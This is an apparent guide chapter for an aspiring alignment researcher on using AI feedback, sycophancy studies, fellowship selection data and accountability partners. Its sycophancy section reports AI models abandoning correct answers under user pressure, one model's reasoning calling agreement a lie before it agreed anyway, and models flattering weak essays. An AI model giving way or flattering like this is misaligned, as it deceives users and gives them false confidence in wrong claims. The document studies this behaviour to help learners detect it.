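Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested whether authors act on AI feedback, which a survey can't show. They randomly chose about half of 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and emailed their authors a private link to AI feedback. They didn't contact the other authors. Over the next month, authors who were sent the link posted an average of 0.044 revisions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the others.

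That is a relative increase of about 12.5 percent, but in absolute terms it is small:

0.044 − 0.039 = 0.005 revisions per paper

The researchers got one extra revision for about every 200 papers they sent feedback on. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback must have been larger.

The increase was 20 percent for papers whose contacted authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and 19 percent for authors early in their careers. It was also above average for authors with fewer well-cited papers and for papers that cited less earlier work. For the opposite groups, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where authors have few people to ask. This is encouraging for solo learners, but the researchers did not measure how many colleagues anyone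 had. Finding a clear effect in only one of two groups also doesn't prove that the groups responded differently.

Nobody judged whether the new versions were better. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of the paper. An automatic comparison of old and new versions suggested more substantive changes, but the researchers treat it as exploratory. People can also respond to AI feedback without reconsidering anything. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that reviewers at the ICLR conference who revised their reviews after AI feedback mostly added detail or made the wording clearer.

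The preprint experiment used models from early 2024, and current ones probably give better comments. But better models don't remove the risk of revising just to get a better review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, describes experiments in which authors could use repeated AI feedback to get a more favorable assessment without better evidence. A learner can do this by accident if she keeps rewriting until the model returns no more criticisms. For example, if she adds "may" to every sentence the model flagged, it might stop flagging overclaims even though she still hasn't run the missing control.

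### Models that give way

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Much of the best-known research on it concerns models that few people still use, but the problem persists in newer ones. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2026 on 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. A second language model played a user who firmly believed the assumption, never conceded, and made a new argument in every message. The table shows how often each model ended up endorsing the false assumption.

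| Model | Within 5 replies | Within 25 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model where even the first answer failed to correct the assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of the judgments agreed with 88.

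In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, and maintained this for several replies, but agreed with the user in the twelfth. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the right answer in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analyzed. A model that knows more about interpretability might therefore give way just as easily. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44 percent of the messages that used them.

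Most real users are less stubborn than the simulated one and would eventually accept a good explanation. But someone who has spent three months on a result has a strong reason to keep arguing, and she can always reply that the model has overlooked something.

How she asks matters even in a single message. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models, some as recent as October 2026, to answer yes or no about personal decisions such as a cat's name or a job offer. Newer models tended to resist an obvious request for approval. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Sounding unsure didn't help either, because "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "right?".

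Despite the title, Parikh's questions were not about papers. Neither option was wrong, so a model that agreed was not making an error. Still, when the engineer asks which layer to use, she has good reason to leave out sentences such as "I've decided to use layer 14".

She can also test a model for flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measures one kind of sycophancy with matched pairs of prompts that present the same personal conflict from opposite sides. She could similarly give her data to two new chats, one with the conclusion that the probe detects truth and the other with the conclusion that it only detects wording. If the model approves of both write-ups, she shouldn't count its approval of hers as evidence.

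### False breakthroughs

Some people have talked with an agreeable model until they believed they had made a major discovery. By September 2025 this was common enough for eggsyntax (2025) to publish *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a guide for people in that situation. It lists typical signs: the person has never published peer-reviewed work in the field, and their confirmation of the breakthrough came from a model, in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier chats turned on. The theory often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The model's replies may include the claim that the person's doubts show the idea is valid.

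The guide's first test takes a few minutes. The person opens a leading model that has never seen the idea, ideally from a new account, and attaches a description of the work without saying whose it is. The guide suggests asking for a summary, then whether the work is scientifically valid and new, and whether the mathematics is correct. It also suggests telling the model that some people do good research with AI models and others have fooled themselves, and asking which applies here. The person should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. If the answer is critical, they should not take it back to the model they used first, because its reply may persuade them to dismiss the criticism. A second, slower test is to write down a specific prediction and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

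Eggsyntax had tried the prompt on one real case before publishing the guide. When a reader asked for more, eggsyntax ran it on three posts that LessWrong had rejected, using two models for each. Two posts got low or low-to-moderate marks for validity. The third proposed building general AI out of existing techniques. GPT-5 described it as a measured plan, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the individual parts but found no reason to think that combining them would work. Eggsyntax considered these results fairly reasonable. But the trial included no good posts, so a model that criticized everything would have looked just as useful.

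Another reader tried the prompt on their own essay, which they called crank-flavored and which argued that aging is largely a defense against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it a masterful piece of writing. GPT-5 rated its validity moderate to high. Claude gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 for novelty, which the reader thought was closest to the truth. Eggsyntax later planned to stop recommending Gemini for the test because it slipped into flattery even with this prompt. These models are now more than a year old, but the example shows how much a verdict can depend on which model a person uses.

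Other readers objected to the guide itself. One pointed out that scientists do plenty of good work without a testable hypothesis, such as collecting observations or finding a simpler explanation for known results. Eggsyntax largely agreed but kept the requirement, because people who had fooled themselves would assume they were the exception. Another reader complained that the prompt never asks whether anyone needs the result, even though work can be correct and new but still useless. They also recommended asking a model to search for earlier work instead of asking "Is this novel?", because a search that finds nothing is better evidence than a yes.

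The same reader disliked deciding in advance how much to trust the answer, and preferred to consider each criticism on its merits. Eggsyntax replied that people who have fooled themselves have usually had plenty of comments on the details already, and find it easy to dismiss an answer they don't like. A learner can do both. Before she reads the review, the engineer can decide that if the model names a serious flaw, she will postpone her post until an experiment, rather than a clever reply, has addressed it.

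### Judging ideas nobody has tried

The engineer may also want a model to tell her which of her ideas to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models can do this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers chose the higher-scored proposal about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, and most of the other models did about as well as chance.

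With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 10 points

so even Fable 5 may have been close to guessing. It did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answered it.

Human judgment was also less reliable than the 77 percent suggests. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, and with unclear cases included, they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. One expert's quick opinion about two similar ideas may therefore be hardly better than a model's. The test also measures only agreement with the researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed.

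Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the six models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If a learner asks a model to choose between her plan and one it wrote, it will probably choose its own.

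These results look less favorable than those of the AAAI pilot, probably because the models had different material to work with. In the pilot, the system could compare a paper's claims with its reported results and run code to check them. In *TASTE*, the model predicts which of two untried projects experts would value, without seeing how either would turn out. Epoch's graders look at finished work, which can fail because of one poor choice about what to emphasize.

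A model may well notice a flaw in how the engineer tested her probe on negated statements. It is much less reliable at judging whether truth probes are worth six months of her time, so she should ask a person about that.

### A procedure for getting criticism

The engineer can start with the one-page summary she wrote for her emails. She removes her name and any hint of what she hopes to hear, opens a new chat with memory turned off, and attaches the page with a request like this:

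> Here is a short report on an experiment. What flaw is most likely to make its main claim false? Point to the sentence where it occurs, and describe the smallest experiment that would show whether you are right. If you find no serious flaw, say so.

She then asks about the test data, the baselines, the statistics and earlier work, each in a separate chat, and repeats everything with a model from another company. She doesn't have to invent another author, because leaving the name off the page is enough to hide whose work it is.

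Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure and not others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Leave out the author and the hoped-for answer | Parikh found that a stated preference increases agreement, but only tested personal decisions. For research, a few users report that it helps. |
| Ask about one type of flaw at a time | Biswas and colleagues found many more planted flaws this way, with a system that also had tools. |
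| Ask for the most damaging flaw | Untested, but it addresses the complaint that AI reviews dwell on minor issues. |
| Start a new chat and don't argue | Tang and colleagues found that models gave way more often as conversations got longer. |
| Use a second model | Untested as a method, though different models gave very different verdicts on the aging essay. |
| Decide in advance how much the answer will count | Untested advice from eggsyntax. |

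A second model helps only if it notices different things. Suppose each model misses 36 percent of serious flaws, as the AAAI system did. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same flaw

0.36 × 0.36 = 13 percent

of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 36 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

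Checking each criticism by experiment is the most important step, because it works even if the model is wrong. One model might object that negated statements are longer than plain ones, so the probe's score of 61 percent could be due to length. The engineer can lengthen her plain statements with harmless words, turning "Paris is in France" into "Paris is, as of this year, in France". If the probe still gets about 94 percent, length alone doesn't explain the drop. Another model might claim she trained on the test statements, which she can settle by comparing the two files. She should write down each criticism, the check and the result, so she can show a human reader which objections she has already dealt with.

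This can't reveal a flaw that neither model mentioned. To test whether the models would catch such a flaw, she can plant one in a copy of the report. She changes the description so that reworded versions of the same fact appear in both the training and the test data, then sends the copy through the same procedure. If both models miss the leak, she knows not to rely on them for that kind of mistake. She can also send them a short published experiment that later researchers have confirmed. If they describe its most damaging flaw in the same alarmed tone they used for hers, she can't use the tone to judge how serious her problem is.

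## What does acceptance or rejection by a program reveal?

So far the engineer's reviewers, human and AI, have judged her experiment. To find out how she compares with other people who want to do alignment research, she can apply to a program. The program has to decide whether she is worth a mentor's time, so its answer is more informative than an upvote, and it usually comes by a known date. Many people apply repeatedly. MATS, a 12-week research program in Berkeley and London, encourages this and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

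An applicant always learns the decision and roughly how far she got. She may also learn how she did on a test, but she seldom learns why she failed. Linsefors (2023) explains this in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, drawing on experience of selecting people for AI Safety Camp and other events. If a program accepts everyone above a fixed bar, the organizers have to work out why an applicant falls short, so they can easily tell her. If it has a fixed number of places, they skim the list for the strongest candidates. Most of the others didn't stand out, and the organizers have no more specific reason to share.

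### How programs choose, and what they tell people they reject

For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked for each applicant's background, two references, written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. People who wanted to do experimental work then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Those who did well enough applied to streams, which are research groups led by one or more mentors. Mentors often interviewed applicants or set them a work test, then ranked the people they wanted. A matching process combined these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

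SPAR, an online program, lets people apply to individual projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* says that each project's mentor decides separately whom to accept. Anthropic says that for its Fellows Program, it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and that applicants don't need a PhD or published papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the selection stages as an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a discussion of research.

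The application test for Astra, a program at the Constellation research center, may be the closest to actual research. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes getting a topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. The table's last column relies mainly on that comparison.

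| Program | Main tests | What a rejected applicant may hear |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Reasoning, research taste and coding tests, then a mentor's interview or work test | A letter that depends on the stage she reached, with personal comments in at least one late-stage case |
| SPAR | Written answers for each project, then a short interview with the mentor | General advice, with a separate letter for the top 10 percent |
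| Astra | Coding test, five-hour research assessment, interview | What the program looks for and what made past applicants stand out |

MATS sent its personal comments to an applicant who had reached the third round. They were long and dealt with the applicant's work test, but a language model had generated much of the text. Anyone who gets such comments should check them as they would any other AI review.

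Other letters are much less useful. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026) describes applying to every open fellowship and receiving several rejections before being accepted to MATS. The rejection letters tended to say that the program had been impressed by the applicant's profile, without suggesting what to improve. Almost every program also tells nearly all applicants to reapply, so the engineer can't use that advice to judge her own chances.

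### Figures from one MATS round

The most detailed public figures come from the MATS analysis that a bug with empty columns nearly spoiled. It is a set of 31 reports generated on May 10, 2026, with no author listed, and MATS doesn't appear to have published its own version. The author evidently had access to application scores and mentors' ratings, but outsiders can't check the data. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals for MATS's summer 2026 program.

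| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other attention from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Passing the first stage meant very little, since nine out of ten people did. At the end of the process, 63 people were put on the waitlist although at least one stream wanted them. They missed out on an offer more because places were limited than because they lacked ability.

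The largest cut came in the middle, where a language model scored applicants' materials. For experimental work, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

The program first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams she wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two people each earn 3 out of 4 for research, technical and soft skills. The one with directly relevant experience gets 3.0, and the one with distant experience gets

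0.50 × 3 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.4

Experimental applicants at the last stage averaged 2.46. A software engineer who does careful work could therefore fail to reach that stage because her work is in another field. She might improve her chances more with a small alignment project than with another year of engineering.

Returning applicants did better than newcomers. Streams ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Among experimental applicants at the last stage, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent. The analysis concludes that mentors at that stage don't see the two groups very differently, but its own figures don't support this well. The ratio between the groups falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, while the difference grows from 9 percentage points to 11. (The analysis counts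 791 experimental applicants at the last stage here and 638 in its totals, apparently because it defines the stage in two ways.)

This doesn't show that applying again improves a person's chances. People who came close the first time may be more likely to return than those who were rejected early. Returning applicants may also have learned more about alignment, or just how to fill in the form. The data don't include how far applicants got on earlier attempts, so nobody can separate these explanations.

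### Does selection predict research performance?

MATS mentors rate the people they supervise on skill in their area, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how much of the variation in these ratings the applications could explain in three rounds of the program. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a coding test the program used in the same rounds.

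| MATS round | Variation in ratings explained by applications | Chance that an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 8% | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 34% | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 26% | 78% | +0.02 |

If ratings and predictions follow bell curves, a formula that explains 34 percent of the variation in ratings would pick the higher-rated of two fellows about 70 percent of the time, and one that explains 8 percent would do so about 59 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high, because each calculation used only 55 to 67 people, and a formula with many predictors fits a small group partly by chance. Among 67 people, nine meaningless predictors would on average appear to explain 9/66, or 14 percent, of the variation.

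Coding test scores helped predict who got in, but among those admitted, people with higher scores did not get better ratings from mentors. Mentors rated only the people the program admitted, so this result doesn't show that coding ability is unimportant.

Suppose a program admits the top 5.7 percent of applicants by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. Scores among those admitted will be bunched together, with only 0.38 times the spread of the whole group. The correlation among them will be

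0.5 × 0.38 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.38²) = 0.21

With 70 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.24, so this would be hard to distinguish from no relationship. A fairly good screen can therefore look useless in a study that includes only the people it let through.

MATS didn't admit people by the coding test alone, so this effect was weaker for that test, but a second effect probably added to it. If mentors accept low coding scores only from people who are excellent in other ways, the low scorers they admit will be unusually good researchers. This can hide the value of coding skill or even make the correlation negative.

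Other selection processes have the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found little relationship between selection factors and the later performance of new doctors at five emergency medicine programs, but they too could study only people who had been admitted. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a similar result for a student group's fellowship. In some rounds, the group admitted most of the people it interviewed, so a narrow range of scores among those admitted explains less of that result, though the rounds were small.

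Tracking what happens to rejected applicants would give better evidence. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programs and found that none had published such a follow-up. She suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, since most programs already have the scores and contact details. Until someone does this, no one can say how many rejected applicants would have done well.

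In summer 2026, applicants' results also varied from one test to another. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the central score and results on a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI ran for their joint stream. Only 87 people had finished the test, and all of them had already passed earlier screens. Another test asked applicants to judge a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47 percent of those who exceeded expectations on it and 12 percent of those who fell below them. Results on this test also had almost no correlation with the central score, so a learner who does badly on one may do well on the other.

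The central score alone would also have excluded some people whom mentors wanted. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports on 14 applicants whose scores were too low to pass, but whom MATS let through because they had done very well on the coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed in the ordinary way. These groups are small, and the rankings measure mentors' preferences rather than applicants' later performance.

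Mentors want different things. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 streams' rankings of applicants with the central score and found correlations from −0.60 to +0.88. Part of this range is due to chance rather than differences in what mentors want, because some streams ranked only five people, and two unrelated rankings of five people commonly have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

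Experienced people also revise their opinions of beginners. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers on early impressions and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first been judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

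### How much one answer should change her mind

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether she is ready, meaning that she would do well in a program if she got in. She assumes that a ready applicant has a 20 percent chance of an offer and an unready one has a 2 percent chance, and she starts from even odds. After an offer, the chance that she is ready is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91 percent

After a rejection, it is

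0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 45 percent

The offer is strong evidence because unready people rarely get one. The rejection is weak evidence because most ready people get one too. If three programs reject her independently, the chance falls to

0.80³ / (0.80³ + 0.98³) = 35 percent

What a decision tells her also depends on how likely she was to be ready before she applied. If only one applicant in five is ready and she has no reason to think she is unusual, an offer raises her chance of being ready from 20 percent to 71 percent, and a rejection lowers it to 17 percent. These figures are assumed and would differ for a program with different standards.

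Rejections from different programs aren't independent of each other, because she probably sends every program the same résumé and the same description of her truth probes. If her résumé leaves out her best project, every program will miss it. Astra even accepts coding scores and references from MATS.

SPAR's figures fit this. In fall 2025, people who applied to one or two projects had a 13 percent chance of getting into at least one. For three to five projects the figure was 20 percent, and for six to ten it was 33. Taking the middle of each range, independent decisions would have given someone with eight applications a chance of about

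1 − 0.87^(8/1.5) = 52 percent

The actual figure is well below this, even though people who send eight applications are probably keener than average. They may write each application with less care, or run out of projects that suit them. Applying to more projects still seems worthwhile, especially less popular ones, since the number of applications per project ranged from five to 249.

The engineer can include a shared weakness in her calculation. Suppose half of ready applicants write clearly and have a 40 percent chance at each program, while the other half write so badly that they have none. A ready applicant's average chance is still 20 percent, but her chance of three rejections is now

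0.5 × 0.60³ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.61

instead of 0.51. After three rejections the engineer's chance of being ready is then 39 percent, not 35. If she is ready, the chance that her writing is to blame is 0.5 / 0.61, or 82 percent. Before she sends the same text to a fourth program, she should ask someone to read it and tell her what they think she has done. Linsefors found that applicants easily overestimate how much an application conveys, and only understood this after reading other people's.

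A rejection means something quite different depending on when it comes. Suppose 80 percent of ready applicants and 25 percent of unready ones reach the last stage, and the chances of an offer stay at 20 and 2 percent. Starting again from even odds, the chance that she is ready is

rejected before the last stage: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.75) = 21 percent

rejected at the last stage: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.23) = 72 percent

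So a late rejection should make her more confident than she was before she applied. The assumptions are invented but not far-fetched. If about a fifth of applicants were ready, these assumptions would produce almost exactly the shares of applicants who reached the last stage and who got offers at MATS in summer 2026.

One person's results can also differ widely between programs. yeedrag got a perfect score on the MATS coding test and reached a work test, but received no offer. MARS also rejected yeedrag, while Astra and ERA accepted. SPAR first sent a rejection from every project, then reversed it after two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag asked what had happened. If yeedrag had applied only to MATS and MARS, both results would have been rejections.

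Mentors within one program can disagree about an applicant as much as conference reviewers disagree about a paper. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 round in which the applicant received interview invitations from 12 mentors and acceptances from five. One of the five had set written questions that the applicant hadn't had time to answer.

### What applying costs

yeedrag spent about 61 hours on seven programs, counting only once a coding test that two of them shared. MATS took 22 of those hours and ERA took 3.5. Someone who studies eight hours a week would need almost eight weeks for all seven, which is long enough for several small experiments. The applicant from 2024 spent 31 hours on MATS alone, though with an unusual number of interviews.

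A learner can limit the time she spends applying because the early stages are short. Most people finished the first form for summer 2026 in one to two hours, according to MATS (2026). She takes the long tests only if she gets that far, and a decision at that stage is also more informative. Many programs ask similar questions, so she can reuse her best answers. She shouldn't have an AI model write them, since MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns that this may disqualify her.

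Deadlines can make the tests less fair to people with jobs. The applicant who tried every open fellowship found that several programs set their second-round deadlines for the same weekend. Testing software also caused trouble when one monitored session ended partway through without explanation, and the applicant could submit the work only because of a separate screen recording. If something like this happens to the engineer, her score will be a poor measure of her coding.

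Preparing an application can teach an applicant something even if the program's response doesn't. *Research Without Permission* describes its writer's applications to several AI companies and fellowships, which led to no offers and sometimes no reply. But each application forced the writer to state an idea more precisely. Friends who read the resulting essays were encouraging but rarely challenged the ideas. Useful criticism came only after the writer posted the ideas in AI communities, where strangers had no reason to be kind. An applicant can likewise send the research proposal from her application to someone who works on the topic.

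Preparing for a test can also take time away from research. MATS suggests practising coding challenges if a stream has a coding screen, and a few hours of practice make sense for the engineer so that an unfamiliar format doesn't lower her score. A month of practice would raise her score without making her a much better researcher, so the score would be a less accurate measure of her ability. MATS also lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects as evidence that mentors value. The engineer can produce these by doing research, and she keeps them if the program turns her down. The 2024 applicant regretted reading mentors' old papers so closely, and thought that practice at coming up with research ideas would have been more useful.

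Rejection can also discourage people enough to leave. The comparison of rejection letters gives this as a reason to write better ones, but it relies on its writer's experience and doesn't count how many people quit. A learner who knows that one rejection lowers her estimate only from 50 percent to 45 has less reason to treat it as conclusive. SPAR similarly tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and rejects can be small, though a program that wants people to reapply has an interest in saying so.

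Before each application, the engineer can write down her chance of passing the first stage, reaching the last one and getting an offer. In the summer 2026 MATS round, 90 percent of applicants passed the first stage, 37 percent reached the last and 6 percent got an offer. These rates are a fair baseline for MATS, and she can score her forecasts against them as she does for papers. She should also write down which part of her application she expects to fail. Applying in two rounds a year, for at most perhaps 25 hours each, would leave most of her time for research.

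The stage where she keeps getting rejected can guide what she changes. If three programs reject her written application, she should add a project closer to alignment and have someone read the application. If she passes that stage but fails coding tests at several programs, she probably needs practice writing code without an AI assistant. If she keeps reaching interviews without getting an offer, she may only need to apply to different mentors.

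## Do partners, study groups and public logs help?

If no program accepts the engineer, she can still find another learner to work with. A partner might keep her working or catch her mistakes, but may not do both. For example, a partner who asks every Friday whether she ran her experiment may get her to run it but not notice that she used the wrong data.

### Reporting progress

An accountability partner is someone to whom a learner regularly reports her goals and progress. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 138 experiments, which had 19,951 participants in total. In each experiment, randomly chosen participants were prompted to monitor their progress toward a goal. The prompts improved goal attainment by d = 0.40, so a typical person who received them did better than about 66 percent of those who didn't.

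The true effect may be smaller. Small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, and a correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.19, or 58 percent. Harkin and colleagues point out that the correction can lower the estimate too much when results vary as widely as these did. The larger experiments alone gave an estimate of 0.33. Most of the experiments concerned health goals, such as losing weight or controlling blood pressure, where people can easily measure their progress.

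The effect also depended on what people did with the information.

| What people did with their progress | Effect on reaching the goal (d) |
|---|---|
| Monitored it in public | 0.55 |
| Reported it to someone | 0.47 |
| Kept it private | 0.19 |
| Wrote it down | 0.43 |
| Didn't write it down | 0.29 |

These figures come from different experiments, so something other than publicity could explain part of the gap. In one of the public experiments, for example, people weighed themselves at a weight loss class. Reporting to someone worked nearly as well as monitoring in public, which suggests that the engineer could get most of the benefit from one partner, without an audience.

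A learner should choose carefully what to report. When people monitored a behavior, such as snacking, the behavior improved a lot (effect size 0.79), but outcomes such as weight showed no reliable change (0.14, from only eight experiments). When they monitored outcomes, the outcomes improved (0.62), but the behavior showed no reliable change (0.17, from only four experiments). Although the evidence is limited, a learner who reports her hours may well end up with more hours and no better research. She can't report how many of her findings are true, because she doesn't know, but she can report things that make a finding more trustworthy, such as controls she ran, predictions she scored and objections she tested.

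### Announcing a plan

Telling people about a plan may make a person less likely to act on it, the opposite of the effect of reporting progress. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, asked 49 psychology students to write down two study plans for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' plans and told the others that the page was a mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose plans nobody had read reported acting on each plan on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose plans had been read.

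Two further experiments measured behavior directly. In one, law students who had said they would make the most of educational opportunities spent 42 minutes on practice cases if the experimenter had noticed this intention, and 46 minutes if she hadn't. In the other, aspiring clinical psychologists watched a recorded therapy session. Those strongly committed to the career watched for an average of 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to watch such recordings, and 39 minutes if she hadn't. Among less committed students, whether she noticed made no difference.

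Gollwitzer and colleagues think that when other people notice someone's plan for becoming a psychologist or lawyer, that person partly feels like one already. In a fourth experiment, law students who had told a group their plans felt more like jurists afterwards. By this reasoning, the most dedicated learners have the most to lose from posting "I'm becoming an alignment researcher".

The evidence is limited, though. The four experiments had between 24 and 63 participants, and the large difference in the therapy experiment comes from about a dozen people. Direct replications are hard to find. Glessmer (2025) searched the later literature for *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* and didn't find a clear answer. Some related work fits the theory. *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion* reports that people made less effort to act morally after others had recognized their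 good deeds. The review *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* (Byrka, Sciara and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which medical and law students who had been made to feel less like future professionals posted more pictures of white coats and court clothes on Instagram. Gollwitzer co-wrote that review, so it is not an independent assessment.

In four studies described in *When goals are known* (2019), management researcher Howard Klein and colleagues found that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status than they did. This was apparently because they worried about that person's judgment. Telling someone of lower status had about the same result as telling nobody, according to The Lantern, a student newspaper. In Ohio State University's *Share your goals but be careful whom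 you tell*, Klein advises people to tell someone whose opinion matters to them. He says that advice to keep goals private oversimplifies a single article whose results run counter to most studies, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

These results can all be true, because an experimenter who glances at a student's plan gives some recognition without asking for anything further, while a partner who wants to see last week's plot gives it only for work done. The engineer can therefore tell her plans to one person she respects and wait until the work is done to announce it more widely. But worrying about that person's judgment could lead her to set easy goals or leave out bad results, so she and her partner should agree that a failed experiment counts as a completed goal.

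### What happens at scale

People who study online without supervision usually don't finish. Many massive open online courses have completion rates below 20 percent, or even 10 percent, according to Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*. Some people who drop out only wanted to look around, so dropout rates overstate how many fail to finish a course they meant to complete.

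Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, describes a prompt that asked students before an online course when and how they would fit the work into their lives. Short prompts like this had improved completion in a handful of courses. In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds on a quarter of a million students in 247 courses. Planning prompts increased activity in the first few weeks but not the share of students who finished. Prompts that asked students to connect the course to their own values raised completion among students in developing countries, but only in courses where those students had been finishing less often than others. They concluded that the average effect of such methods can be ten times smaller when they are used across many courses.

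A learner who writes an ambitious study plan in January should expect something similar. The plan may help for a few weeks, but then she needs something that happens every week.

The largest trial of study partners found no clear benefit. Asanov and colleagues worked with over 45,000 high school students in Ecuador who were taking online lessons, many of them from home during the pandemic, and encouraged some to team up remotely with a classmate. Study time rose by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.16, and scores on a knowledge test didn't improve. The results included students who ignored the encouragement, which diluted the effect. The lessons were also part of school, and students in the comparison group already completed an average of 23.6 out of 27, which left little room for improvement. Adults who choose their own study partners might benefit more.

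Monitoring by the education ministry had stronger effects. In some schools, ministry staff received weekly reports on students' progress, while in others only the teachers saw this information. After eight weeks, students in the monitored schools had spent about two more hours on the lessons, although this difference could be chance. They also scored higher on the knowledge test, by 0.11 standard deviations in week 8 and 0.13 in week 11. Schools whose students already did well on national exams gained nothing from the monitoring. A study partner is a weak substitute for a supervisor in this respect, because a partner can't put pressure on the engineer the way a ministry can on a school.

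Money can provide some pressure to study. In the same trial, some students got a lottery ticket for each lesson they finished. They spent about 76 more minutes on the platform but learned no more. When tickets also depended on doing well in the lessons, students spent 91 more minutes and still did no better on the separate test.

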